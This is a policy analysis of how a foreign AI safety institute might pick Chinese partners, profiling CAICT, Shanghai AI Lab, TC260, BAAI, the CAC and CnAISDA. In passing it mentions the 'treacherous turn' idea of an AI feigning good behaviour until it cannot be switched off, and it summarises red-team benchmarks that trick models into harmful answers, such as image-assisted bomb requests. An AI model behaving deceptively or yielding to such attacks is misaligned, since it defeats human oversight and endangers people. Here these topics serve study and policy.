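Closer contact therefore does not necessarily do more political harm. A joint statement may give Beijing more credit than a year of quiet work on a public benchmark. An institute that fears political embarrassment may choose private technical meetings over a conference, and so move towards work that could help a censor or an army.

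Keeping a meeting secret is also a poor way to avoid publicity. If a journalist or legislator discovers it later, the participants will have to explain both the meeting and why they hid it. An undisclosed meeting could be even more dangerous in China, where officials may already suspect anyone who talks to foreigners. Publishing an agenda but holding no press conference would avoid most of the publicity without concealing the meeting.

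## Criteria for choosing a partner

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which Elmgren and Guest published in October 2024, is the only systematic search for potential partners. It is a good source of names, but it covers institutions that resemble the British and American AISIs, and that resemblance does not guarantee that an institution would be a good partner.

### How the 2024 study found its candidates

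For English-language reporting, the researchers relied on Concordia AI's publications, a series by Matt Sheehan and a chapter of Angela Zhang's book *High Wire*. They also searched in Chinese on Google, Sogou (a Chinese search engine) and government websites. They tried two translations of "AI Safety Institute" and combined the Chinese term for "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation.

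The study then required an institution to do at least one kind of AISI work and to be in or close to the government. It left out most university and company groups, as well as bodies that only fund safety research, such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified nine established institutions and a handful of new ones. The nine are three state-backed laboratories, a ministry think tank, a Tsinghua institute, three standards bodies and the internet censor. The study called five of them the most promising, each for particular topics, but this was not an endorsement. The list already included most of the institutions that later formed CnAISDA, according to an August 2025 note on the study's web page.

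The tests are easy to pass, however. An institution that does little safety work could qualify by announcing two projects, even if it finished neither, and the tests don't measure the quality of the work. The second test also favours closeness to the state over independence. Peking University's PAIR laboratory has no entry of its own, although Elmgren and Guest elsewhere call it one of China's key groups working on keeping AI under human control. The tests also don't weigh what a foreign partner would gain against what it might give away. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the censor, passes both, although Elmgren and Guest add separately that it would probably be an undesirable counterpart.

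### Nine criteria and where to check them

Choosing a partner therefore requires answering more questions than finding a counterpart does. An outsider can at least begin to answer each of the questions below from public material, most of it in Chinese.

| Criterion | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Does a team inside the institution work on the chosen topic? | Recent papers, staff pages, lists of who drafted a standard |
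| Competence | Is the work good enough to learn from? | The papers and tests themselves, ideally by running the tests |
| Concern | Does the institution act as if severe risks were real? | Chinese-language speeches, test categories, successive drafts |
| Influence | Do officials or developers do anything differently because of it? | Rules that adopt its proposals, companies that use its tests |
| Military ties | Does it work with or for the armed forces? | Formal agreements, purchasing notices, committee members' employers |
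| Censorship and surveillance | Does it write, enforce or build tools for political control? | Its supervising body, co-authors and customers |
| Legal status | Would the planned exchange break sanctions or export rules? | Official lists, under every name the institution uses |
| Openness | Can an outsider see how it got its results? | Documentation, published questions, replies to technical queries |
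| Reliability | Does it finish what it announces? | Old announcements, compared with what followed |

**Fit and competence.** An institution's name is a poor guide to whether it would be a suitable partner. China's national standards body has one committee for artificial intelligence, TC28/SC42, and another for cybersecurity, TC260. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the cybersecurity committee had done more on the safety of advanced AI. TC260 also covers many other technologies, so an outsider would need to find the few people in it who have written AI safety standards.

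A large number of test questions can mislead people about an institution's competence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, has a safety benchmark with 400,000 questions, but its first round of tests, in early 2024, used 7,343. It published two scores for each model. The "safety score" counted a refusal as a success, so a model that refused every question would have got full marks, while the "responsibility score" gave no credit for refusals. Anyone judging the quality of these tests has to read how CAICT calculates the scores, because the number of questions is almost irrelevant.

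**Concern about severe risks.** A leader's worries may not affect what the institution does. Huang Tiejun, the dean of BAAI, co-wrote a 2021 paper that is among the most detailed in Chinese on how AI might escape human control. It discusses the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until people can no longer switch it off. But Huang did not list BAAI as an affiliation on the paper, and three years later BAAI's testing platform had no tests for loss of control.

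The audience for a statement also matters. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab, wrote an article in a Party newspaper on how to keep humans in control of AI. This is better evidence of concern than a speech at a foreign conference, because Gao was addressing people who could act on it and had no reason to please foreigners. Successive drafts of a document can also be revealing. TC260's guidance of February 2024 mentioned long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but the first draft of the national standard that followed did not.

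**Influence.** By March 2024 CAICT had tested more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. This is weak evidence that it influences developers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that, according to several experts, companies took part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps to sell a product. CAICT also kept the models anonymous when it published the first results of its safety benchmark, so a bad score would not have embarrassed anyone. Better evidence would be that a developer delayed or changed a model after a test, or that a regulation copied an institution's proposal. Such evidence seldom becomes public, so outsiders often rely on job titles and guesswork.

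**Military ties.** An institution's website may not mention the army, so it helps to look at committees connected to the institution. For example, CAICT leads an industry alliance with a working group on the ethics of science and technology, and almost all of the group's guiding experts come from the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military. Links also vary in seriousness. Peng Cheng Lab's formal collaboration with the army's National University of Defense Technology is far more serious than one co-author with a military address.

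**Censorship and surveillance.** A political category in a benchmark may show only that its makers follow China's content rules. Writing those rules, as TC260 does, is worse, and enforcing them, as the CAC does, is worse still. An outsider can also check who works with whom. The United States has sanctioned SenseTime for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang, and some SenseTime staff have also worked at Shanghai AI Lab. The researchers did not measure the size of this overlap or compare it with other institutions. On its own, the overlap is a reason to ask the laboratory questions before sharing anything useful for surveillance.

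**Legal status.** The best-known list of restricted foreign organisations is the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply these organisations with US-controlled goods and technology. A search under one English name can miss an entry. For example, Shanghai AI Lab appears as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center among the drafters of one Chinese standard. An outsider should search for the Chinese name, any parent body and any company that would sign the contract. Finding nothing shows only that no government has listed the institution yet.

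**Openness.** The researchers could not work out what part of CAICT's benchmark measured. Its "AI consciousness" category includes a test for quánlì sùqiú, or "appeals for rights". Written with a different last character, quánlì means "power", and the phrase would refer to AI systems that seek power. CAICT's published diagram had two similar typing errors elsewhere, so the researchers could not rule out a third. They thought "rights" more likely, but a test for power-seeking would have been much closer to a foreign AISI's concerns. A few published sample questions would have settled the matter. An outsider can ask the institution about such ambiguities, and its reply, or failure to reply, can give some indication of what it would be like to work with.

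**Reliability.** In October 2023 the alliance that CAICT leads announced "Deep Alignment", a project to produce a guide to aligning AI with human values, as well as databases and testing tools. A year later, researchers could find no results. A governance website that Shanghai AI Lab launched in 2022 had added only one document from 2024. Many institutions outside China also announce more than they finish, and some work may stay private. A Chinese partner can also lose official permission to continue, even if it has always acted in good faith. The best sign of reliability is a project that has continued through a period of bad relations, as the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua have since 2019.

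### Closeness to the state

Most of these criteria are compatible, and a competent laboratory can also be open, for instance. Influence and hazard are harder to separate because they often have the same source. An institution that officials listen to usually gets its money from the state or answers to a ministry, and the ministry can ask for whatever the institution learns from foreigners.

The CAC is the extreme case. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever kept a model off the market because it could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. A foreign AISI would therefore want to know what the CAC thinks about severe risks, but any technical information it shared with the CAC could help the censors. Peng Cheng Lab presents a similar problem. Its director spoke at a Politburo meeting on AI in 2018 and has often written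 about severe risks. The laboratory is also one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practise attacking and defending computer networks. It might be very good at testing whether AI can hack, but its staff are probably also helping to prepare real attacks.

Whether a government link counts for or against a candidate depends on the purpose of the engagement. Someone who wants to pass a warning to Chinese officials, agree on what counts as an AI incident or change a Chinese standard needs a partner that has one. For someone who wants a better way to detect deception in AI models, the link adds little benefit and creates most of the risk.

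The conflict is less severe if an outsider distinguishes institutions that advise the state from those that exercise its power. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has no regulatory powers and does policy research rather than technical work. Its head, Xue Lan, and its honorary president, Fu Ying, can take an argument to officials, and an argument for testing AI models before release does no harm if it also reaches the army. Because the institute builds no filters or hacking tools, a foreign partner has little reason to discuss how to make them.

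A university group is usually the better choice for technical work that both sides intend to publish. It has academic reasons to explain its methods, and its members may be able to discuss a flawed test without having to defend a ministry's policy. But universities are not necessarily independent of the Party or the military. The Seven Sons, for example, are universities with close military ties.

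Groups outside the state can sometimes offer access too. Concordia AI, for example, worked with CAICT in 2024 to collect companies' best practices for managing the risks of advanced AI. A foreigner who knows Concordia AI may get an introduction to CAICT, and advice on whether it is worth having. But such a group cannot commit the government to anything. Elmgren and Guest thought that an official Chinese AISI would presumably have a standard procedure for involving senior Party figures. An independent group has to rely on personal contacts, who may retire or fall out of favour.

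### Exclusions or a score

One way to combine the information collected on candidates is to score each one on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight for the criterion's importance, and add up the results. Another is to exclude any candidate with a disqualifying fact and then rank the rest.

In this hypothetical example, a foreign institute is choosing among three possible partners for work on tests of whether AI models can hack. It scores each candidate from 0 to 10 in each column, and a 10 in the army column means no known tie to the army.

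| Candidate | Fit | Competence | Concern | Influence | Distance from the army | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber laboratory | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| City AI institute | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| University group | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 32 |

The cyber laboratory has the highest total by three points, although it trains the army's hackers. A director who sees only the totals will not know about the training. If the table included all nine criteria, the laboratory's zero would matter even less, because more good marks would offset it.

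Giving the army column enough weight to push an unacceptable candidate to last place also exaggerates small differences between acceptable ones. If the column counts three times, the totals become 36, 49 and 50, and the cyber laboratory falls to last place. But the university group also overtakes the city institute because of a single mark in the army column, which may be only a guess.

Excluding unacceptable candidates before scoring avoids this. The institute rules out any candidate that trains military hackers, which removes the cyber laboratory, and compares the other two on the remaining four columns. The city institute scores 25 and the university group 23, a margin narrow enough that the institute could reasonably choose the university group if it cared more about competence than influence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* follows similar reasoning without stating a formal rule. It credits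 Peng Cheng Lab with relevant safety research and a concerned director, but leaves it off the list of most promising counterparts and calls it less suitable because of its military links.

Exclusion requires deciding which military ties disqualify a candidate. A ban on any connection with the army, however remote, might leave hardly any large Chinese institution, while a ban only on institutions that do military work on the same subject as the project would leave many more. The institute should write the rule down before it looks at the candidates, or it will be tempted to adjust the rule for a favourite. It should also specify which kinds of contact the rule covers, since a laboratory that is unacceptable for joint testing may be harmless on a conference panel.

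It seems right to exclude a candidate from most technical projects if the law bars the planned exchange, if the project would contribute to the candidate's military work, or if the candidate has a direct role in censorship or surveillance that the project would make easier. Fit, competence, concern, influence, openness and reliability are better used to rank candidates, although one that explains nothing about its methods is hardly worth ranking for joint technical work.

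The two methods also treat missing information differently. If nobody can find out whether a candidate works with the army, a scorer will probably enter a 5, which treats the unknown as an average result. Under an exclusion rule, the institute has to decide whether to ask, wait or limit itself to work it would be willing to publish. Excluding first can also leave no candidates, whereas scoring always ranks one first, even if all of them are bad choices.

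### What official guidance requires

Governments have written rules and advice for universities on "research security", which covers most of the hazards above. The EU's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* defines it as managing three kinds of risk. Foreign states might get critical knowledge for military or intelligence purposes, they might interfere with research or make researchers censor themselves, and someone might use the results to suppress fundamental rights. The United States relies more on exclusions, while the EU asks institutions to weigh several factors together.

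In the United States, the two lists that matter most for choosing a partner both come from the Defense Department. The Section 1286 list names foreign academic institutions that the department considers a security threat, and the Section 1260H list names Chinese military companies. Congress has barred the department from funding universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the 1286 list, and in January 2026 the department prohibited collaboration with entities on the 1260H list in research it funds (AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026)). Researchers without defence funding can still check potential partners against both lists. The defence act for 2026 also calls for an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research, which should help with a criterion that is hard to check from abroad.

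Other American rules govern the university's own conduct. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must certify that they have a research security programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* lists its four elements as cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and, where appropriate, export control training. In February 2026 universities were still waiting for federal agencies to implement the certification requirement, according to the Association of American Universities. Five agencies had set their own start dates for compulsory training, the last in August 2026. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warns that deadlines differ between agencies and that an incorrect certification could expose a university to a claim that it defrauded the government.

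**United Kingdom.** Britain leaves more to judgement. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has required grant holders to carry out due diligence since 2021 (*Trusted research and innovation*). UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation principles and expectations* suggests that they may also need to check individuals who would get access to data or buildings through a partner. The University of Glasgow's *Trusted Research* tells researchers that due diligence "rests ultimately" with them, and that they must comply with export controls and the National Security and Investment Act.

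Institutions can get help from a UK government team of 19 people. *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) reports that its advisers have dealt with more than 155 institutions and managed over 500 cases since March 2022, and that AI is among their most common topics. Universities raised most of the detailed cases themselves, so the service depends on someone noticing a problem and asking for help.

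**European Union.** Under the Council's recommendation, institutions should consider their own weaknesses, such as dependence on foreign money, together with the sensitivity of the research, the partner's country and the partner itself. Checks on the partner should cover sanctions, military links, the affiliations of its staff and how it intends to use the results. FECYT's *Risk Analysis*, a checklist from Spain's science foundation, adds past scandals and how open the partner was during negotiations.

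The recommendation also says that policies should be "country-agnostic", meaning that they should aim to identify risks wherever they come from. This is in some tension with a separate assessment of the partner's country, which covers its human rights record and any policy of military-civil fusion. But the country is the same for all Chinese institutions, so the choice among them depends on the partner and the research.

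The recommendation is not binding, and part of the promised help is not ready. The European Commission says in *Research Security* that it is building a platform to help universities check foreign partners and setting up a European centre of expertise. The Academic Cooperation Association expects both in 2027. In October 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said that research security would also be part of a planned law, the European Research Area Act (Science|Business). The Commission has now proposed the act, but Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, expect it to take a long time to become law.

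All this guidance covers what can go wrong in much more detail than what makes a partner worth having. A university could complete every check and still choose a Chinese group that has no army links but no interest in severe AI risks. However, the EU says it aims to "manage rather than to avoid risk", and some of its advice applies after a university has chosen a partner. It recommends that agreements with foreign partners cover academic freedom, reciprocity and the use of results, and include an exit strategy in case the partner breaks the terms. For work on AI tests, the partners could agree in advance who keeps the questions, who may publish the scores and what each side must delete if the project ends early.

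## The Chinese institutions compared

No single Chinese institution does everything the British AISI does. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which Shanghai institutions build much of the infrastructure for testing advanced models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what rules should follow. Their account is based on the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai where every institution was showing its best work. Even so, this division explains why an outsider who wants test methods, a say in standards and access to officials will probably need more than one Chinese contact.

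The institutions overlap. Their staff sit on one another's committees, and most of the technical ones have some formal link to the CAC, China's chief censor.

### CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose main job is to grow Chinese industry. CAICT has tested AI systems since 2018. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had more than 500 members in 2021.

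CAICT calls its testing platform Fangsheng, after the earliest standard measure in Chinese history. It developed the platform with BAAI, Tianjin University and a state laboratory, and uses it to measure how capable, useful and safe models are. The first safety round, in early 2024, covered eight models, including one from the American company Meta. The 12 categories included gender bias, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies". That August, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT added attacks to the questions to try to trick models into giving answers they would normally refuse.

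Its later work is closer to a foreign AISI's. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In a long report, the think tank also acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank is almost certainly CAICT, which published a report of this kind in November 2025. Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* summarizes that report in English.

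CAICT's experts contribute to legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view, so its findings can easily reach officials. It has less influence over companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (Ding, 2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first safety tests of 2026, so a developer that expects a bad result can presumably stay away.

The main hazard of working with CAICT is that it answers to a ministry that promotes the companies CAICT tests. Its test questions also cover politically sensitive content, and scholars from universities close to the army advise its alliance on ethics. CAICT is a suitable partner for comparing test methods. The misuse of coding models would be a good place to start, because both sides worry about it and CAICT has results that an outside institute could try to reproduce.

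### Shanghai AI Lab

The Shanghai city government funds this laboratory, which opened in 2020. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, directed it until his death in late 2023. That may explain why its staff overlaps with that of SenseTime, which is under sanctions, but it also means that the connection once included the laboratory's director. Zhou Bowen, a former IBM researcher, took over in 2024.

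Its best-known safety product is SALAD-Bench, a public set of tests from June 2024 that covers six areas of harm. Researchers can use it to test models and to find out whether a particular attack gets past a particular defence. MM-SafetyBench, an earlier benchmark from the laboratory, showed that a model is more likely to explain how to make a bomb if the request comes with a picture of one than if the picture is unrelated, a result that a foreign tester can check in an afternoon.

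The laboratory has focused more on severe risks since then. Its July 2025 framework included tests of hazardous biological knowledge. At the 2026 conference, Zhou presented a single process for testing models and AI agents. It covers their capabilities, safety and tool use, and how the results change during development. Zhou has argued since 2024 that safety should advance in step with capability, an idea he calls the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line on a graph of one against the other.

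Chinese developers widely use the laboratory's testing platform, OpenCompass. In 2024 it had more than ten times as many stars on the software site GitHub as BAAI's rival platform. Stars are a rough sign of interest among programmers. The laboratory also leads a working group on safety testing whose members include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

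Because the laboratory trains advanced models itself, its staff understand testing better than outsiders who can only use a model through a chat window could. For the same reason, anything a foreign partner explains about drawing out a model's full ability could improve the laboratory's own products. Its rivals may also hesitate to give it their unreleased models.

The working group poses a different risk because it belongs to an industry association that the CAC manages. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a SenseTime subsidiary all helped draft a guide to testing models that handle both images and text. The ministry may have wanted only to stop fraud and fake pictures, but an outsider should keep methods for recognising people or their opinions out of any joint project. Outside that area, Shanghai AI Lab is the strongest technical candidate, and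 it suits work on severe risks that uses public questions and downloadable models.

### TC260 and the other standards committees

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, formally answers to the national standards administration, but the Carnegie Endowment places it under the CAC, which guides its AI work.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework shows how official thinking has changed. Version 1.0, from September 2024, sorted AI risks into types and recommended ways to manage them. Like NIST's risk framework in the US, it was voluntary and gave little detail on implementation. Version 2.0 followed a year later, and TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the CAC's data and technology centre.

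TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI is showing signs of improving itself at a growing pace, and calls for attention to whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. One of the five governing principles now includes preventing loss of control, and a long appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The section on principles also calls AI innovation the "first priority", so the new version does not amount to a decision to slow down.

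The framework is still not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thought version 2.0 might preview later standards and regulations. TC260 can turn such ideas into standards. Its working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab's director chairs the group, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a Ministry of Public Security institute and a state security-testing centre (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

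AI agents are among the committee's six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a TC260 report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of which are to be ready for work within two years. Most of the report concerns everyday failures such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which are also relevant to loss of control.

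Engaging with TC260 carries a clear risk because it writes the standard that tells developers how to test for political content. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has kept its influence through the committee's yearly updates while holding back from new binding laws. Outsiders should therefore assume that the CAC will see anything TC260 sees. They can still comment on published drafts without revealing much. The definition of an AI incident would be a timely subject for engagement. TC260 issued guidelines for classifying and handling AI security incidents in September 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and the American and Chinese governments now need a shared definition for their planned alert channel.

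Two other standards groups are less useful for severe risks. TC28/SC42, the national committee for AI in general, has worked on terminology, the Chinese version of an international standard for managing AI, and facial recognition. The natural place for foreigners to engage with it is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. The China Electronics Standardization Association has published a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found too little related work to recommend the association strongly.

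### Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua University founded this policy institute, known as I-AIIG, in 2020. Xue Lan leads it, with Fu Ying as honorary president.

The institute's most concrete product is a yearly conference, the International Forum on AI Cooperation and Governance. In 2023 the forum held a session on the safety of advanced AI, with speakers from Anthropic and from Chinese laboratories. By 2026 the institute was also working on international testing standards and ways for countries to cooperate on them. In July 2026 Xue spoke about how to assess a country's AI capability.

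I-AIIG's influence comes from its people. Besides Xue and Fu, who can reach officials, it had Andrew Yao and the director of Peng Cheng Lab on its academic committee in 2024. Fu and Xiao Qian hold posts at both I-AIIG and Tsinghua's CISS, which runs the talks with Brookings. A foreign visitor who hears the same opinion at both places may have heard it from the same few people, and should not count it as two pieces of evidence.

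Engaging with I-AIIG carries little technical danger. It also studies how to strengthen China's AI industry, but policy discussions give it hardly anything it could build. Xue and Fu have worried about severe risks for years, and the larger danger is that foreigners will mistake their views for the government's. I-AIIG is suited to regular expert dialogue on definitions, thresholds and what Chinese officials might accept, provided that somebody checks what it reports against rules issued later.

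### BAAI

The Beijing city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops large models. The academy has brought experts together on AI safety for longer than most of the other candidates. In 2019 it organised the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuing research on the risks of AI that surpasses humans.

BAAI's yearly conference is perhaps the most prestigious on AI in China. Its safety forums in 2023 and 2024 dealt with questions that matter mainly for very capable systems, such as how people can supervise an AI whose work they no longer understand. BAAI also hosted the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. In 2024, its chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, was leading a group writing a standard for evaluating language models at the IEEE, an international engineers' association.

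BAAI's place in the field is harder to judge in late 2026. It is not on Graylin and colleagues' list of the institutions that appeared together in safety sessions at WAIC that July. This may mean little, since the event was in Shanghai and BAAI has its own conference in Beijing, but it does suggest that Shanghai AI Lab has become the more prominent of the two in testing.

The risks of working with BAAI include that it develops advanced models itself and that its FlagEval tests contain political categories. It is also on the US Entity List, which complicates technical exchanges for anyone who handles American technology. BAAI is a suitable partner for public conferences and expert dialogue. Singapore has worked with it on red-teaming, so closer cooperation is possible for some governments, but an American university may not be able to do the same.

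### Peng Cheng Lab

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Peng Cheng Lab as a government-funded laboratory backed by the city of Shenzhen and Guangdong province. The lab's director, Gao Wen, has one of the strongest records on AI risk of any Chinese scientist. He co-wrote *AI Alignment*, a survey of methods for making AI systems do what people intend. Singapore's government cites the survey in detail in its guidance on generative AI. Other researchers at the lab have studied how to mark a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

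The laboratory also has computing power, and in 2021 it supplied the machines used to train two of China's most advanced models. For a foreign partner, though, its role as a cyber range and its tie to a military university outweigh these strengths.

Outsiders can hear Gao's views without working with Peng Cheng Lab, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Gao spoke at I-AIIG's forum in 2023 and at a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in July 2024. Public talks like these convey the director's concern about loss of control and give the lab nothing it could use. Contact should probably go no further than attending them.

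### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The CAC has an unusual double role as an internet censor and China's leading AI regulator. It began as a censor and took on AI regulation through a series of reorganisations. Its review of generative AI products has been compulsory since 2023, which gives it a power over releases that no other Chinese candidate has.

The evidence on whether it would use this power against a severe risk is mixed. In July 2026 people close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control over information. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control would get little support, and that outsiders would do better to propose joint work against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. But in September the framework that the CAC had guided listed preventing loss of control among its principles.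 The same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI's biological risks.

These accounts are compatible, since officials can write about a danger long before their inspectors look for it. It would be much better evidence if CAC reviewers asked a developer whether its model can copy itself or help with a pathogen. Foreign officials could ask directly whether this happens. The evidence supports, at most, talks between governments about what would make the CAC stop a release, because technical help could serve the censors.

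### The city institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

In September 2024, several organisations set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) with the Beijing city government's backing. Its head, Zeng Yi, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. At first the institute produced little beyond plans for an ethics and safety assessment system and a "Safe AI Foundation Model".

It has since produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests covering AI agents acting on their own, robots, AI in scientific research and existential risks. Few other Chinese products come as close to a foreign AISI's concerns. Zeng's contacts abroad are excellent, but the institute's standing depends heavily on him, and it is unclear how much influence it has with Chinese developers or ministries. An exchange of published test methods would suit it well.

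Zeng announced a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. Its website was only in English and mostly linked to other institutions' work. Foreigners could confuse it with CnAISDA, whose Chinese name also contains the word "network".

In July 2024, Shanghai's information security certification centre and a research centre of Shanghai AI Lab created the city's equivalent, the AI Safety Governance Laboratory. Two city departments supported it, including the local branch of the CAC. The laboratory planned to work on standards and governance tools and to support the AI industry's growth. An outsider who wants technical work from Shanghai can go directly to Shanghai AI Lab, whose published tests are easier to examine. The city laboratory would suit someone interested in how local officials certify AI products, as long as the work does not involve content control.

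### Concordia AI, a contrast outside government

Concordia AI is a social enterprise, not part of the state, so it falls outside the definition of a counterpart, but it does some of an AISI's work. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests advanced models and tracks how their risks change. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen several times over and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

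Concordia AI has no power over developers, but it is very good at bringing AI experts and officials together. Its forum at WAIC 2026 included Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. A small foreign non-profit would struggle to arrange such a meeting.

Working with Concordia AI carries two risks. First, foreigners learn much of what they know about Chinese AI safety from its newsletters, and even the 2024 search for counterparts began partly with its publications, so if its staff overlook an institution or soften a criticism, few English-language readers will notice. Second, it needs official tolerance to keep working in Beijing, so a foreign partner should not ask it to publish findings that would put its staff at risk. It is well suited to introductions, translation and work on public tests.

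### CnAISDA, from launch to workshop

In July 2026 CnAISDA still had the eight founding members below.

| Member | What it brings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The best-known experts, the network's address and its telephone number |
| Peking University | Academic research on keeping AI under human control |
| BAAI | Model development and international conferences |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Technical tests and model development |
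| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research, and a co-host for the launch in Paris |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI and its ethics; Zeng Yi's employer |
| CAICT | Tests of commercial models and a link to the industry ministry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Services to industry, and a second link to the ministry |

Singer and colleagues called CCID the most surprising member. It had played only a small part in international discussions of AI, and it works mainly on industrial development, some of it for the military industry. They suggested that CCID might have been included to give the network administrative help, since it already coordinates industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Or the government might have wanted a member to speak for development among so many people concerned with safety.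 The network's Chinese name puts development first, which fits the second explanation a little better, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The CnAISDA network includes neither the CAC, the agency that can stop a release, nor TC260, the committee that writes the main testing standard. Several members work with these bodies in other settings, but a promise from CnAISDA would not bind either one.

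**CnAISDA's official status is unclear too.** Fu Ying wrote that China had established the network "with government support", and Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claims of official backing credible but could not tell which department had given it. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which had recently become more involved in AI policy. Since then, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, has described CnAISDA as "representing China". This wording is stronger, but it comes from an institute inside a member university, not a ministry.

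The network has sought international cooperation from the start. Its launch document proposes that AI safety institutes around the world share best practices, with the United Nations as the central place for consultation. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings. The English proposal is firmer, because a threshold commits somebody to act at a stated level. The difference may be a translator's choice, but anyone negotiating with CnAISDA should agree on the wording in both languages.

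In July 2025 the network hosted WAIC's first plenary session on AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A warning from such an institution on a main stage in Shanghai is better evidence of concern than a speech in Paris.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao opened it by warning of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", and also presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety testing. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well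 developed an organisation's safety practices are. Participants then discussed test methods, whether countries could recognise one another's standards, and what role AI safety institutions should have.

This event was more serious than the launch because people who build tests explained them to foreign specialists. But the members had done the technical work, and the institute's account mentions no joint test, agreed text or plan with a date. Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua. The fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to a state publishing group that explains China to foreign audiences. Seventeen months after its launch, CnAISDA looked like a useful meeting place run by Tsinghua and had not become a testing institute.

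### The network or a member

An outsider could contact CnAISDA as a whole or choose one of its members. The network is a useful first contact because it gives Chinese researchers some official cover for meeting foreigners and lets a foreign government avoid appearing to favour Shanghai over Beijing. It can also bring policy experts and engineers into the same meeting, which a single laboratory might not be able to do.

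It is poorly suited to running joint projects because it had no visible staff or budget of its own in 2025, so a member would have to do the work. Its members also pose very different risks. A document meant for Shanghai AI Lab would reach CCID too, and a legal restriction on BAAI would complicate a project that the other seven members could join more easily.

Suppose the Dutch government wanted to compare tests for AI-assisted hacking. It could attend CnAISDA's next workshop, ask which members work on the subject, and then make a separate agreement with CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab. The agreement would specify which people receive each document and whether they may pass it on. The Dutch could tell the network that the project exists without sending it the tests, which would keep the diplomatic benefit and avoid giving eight institutions material meant for one.

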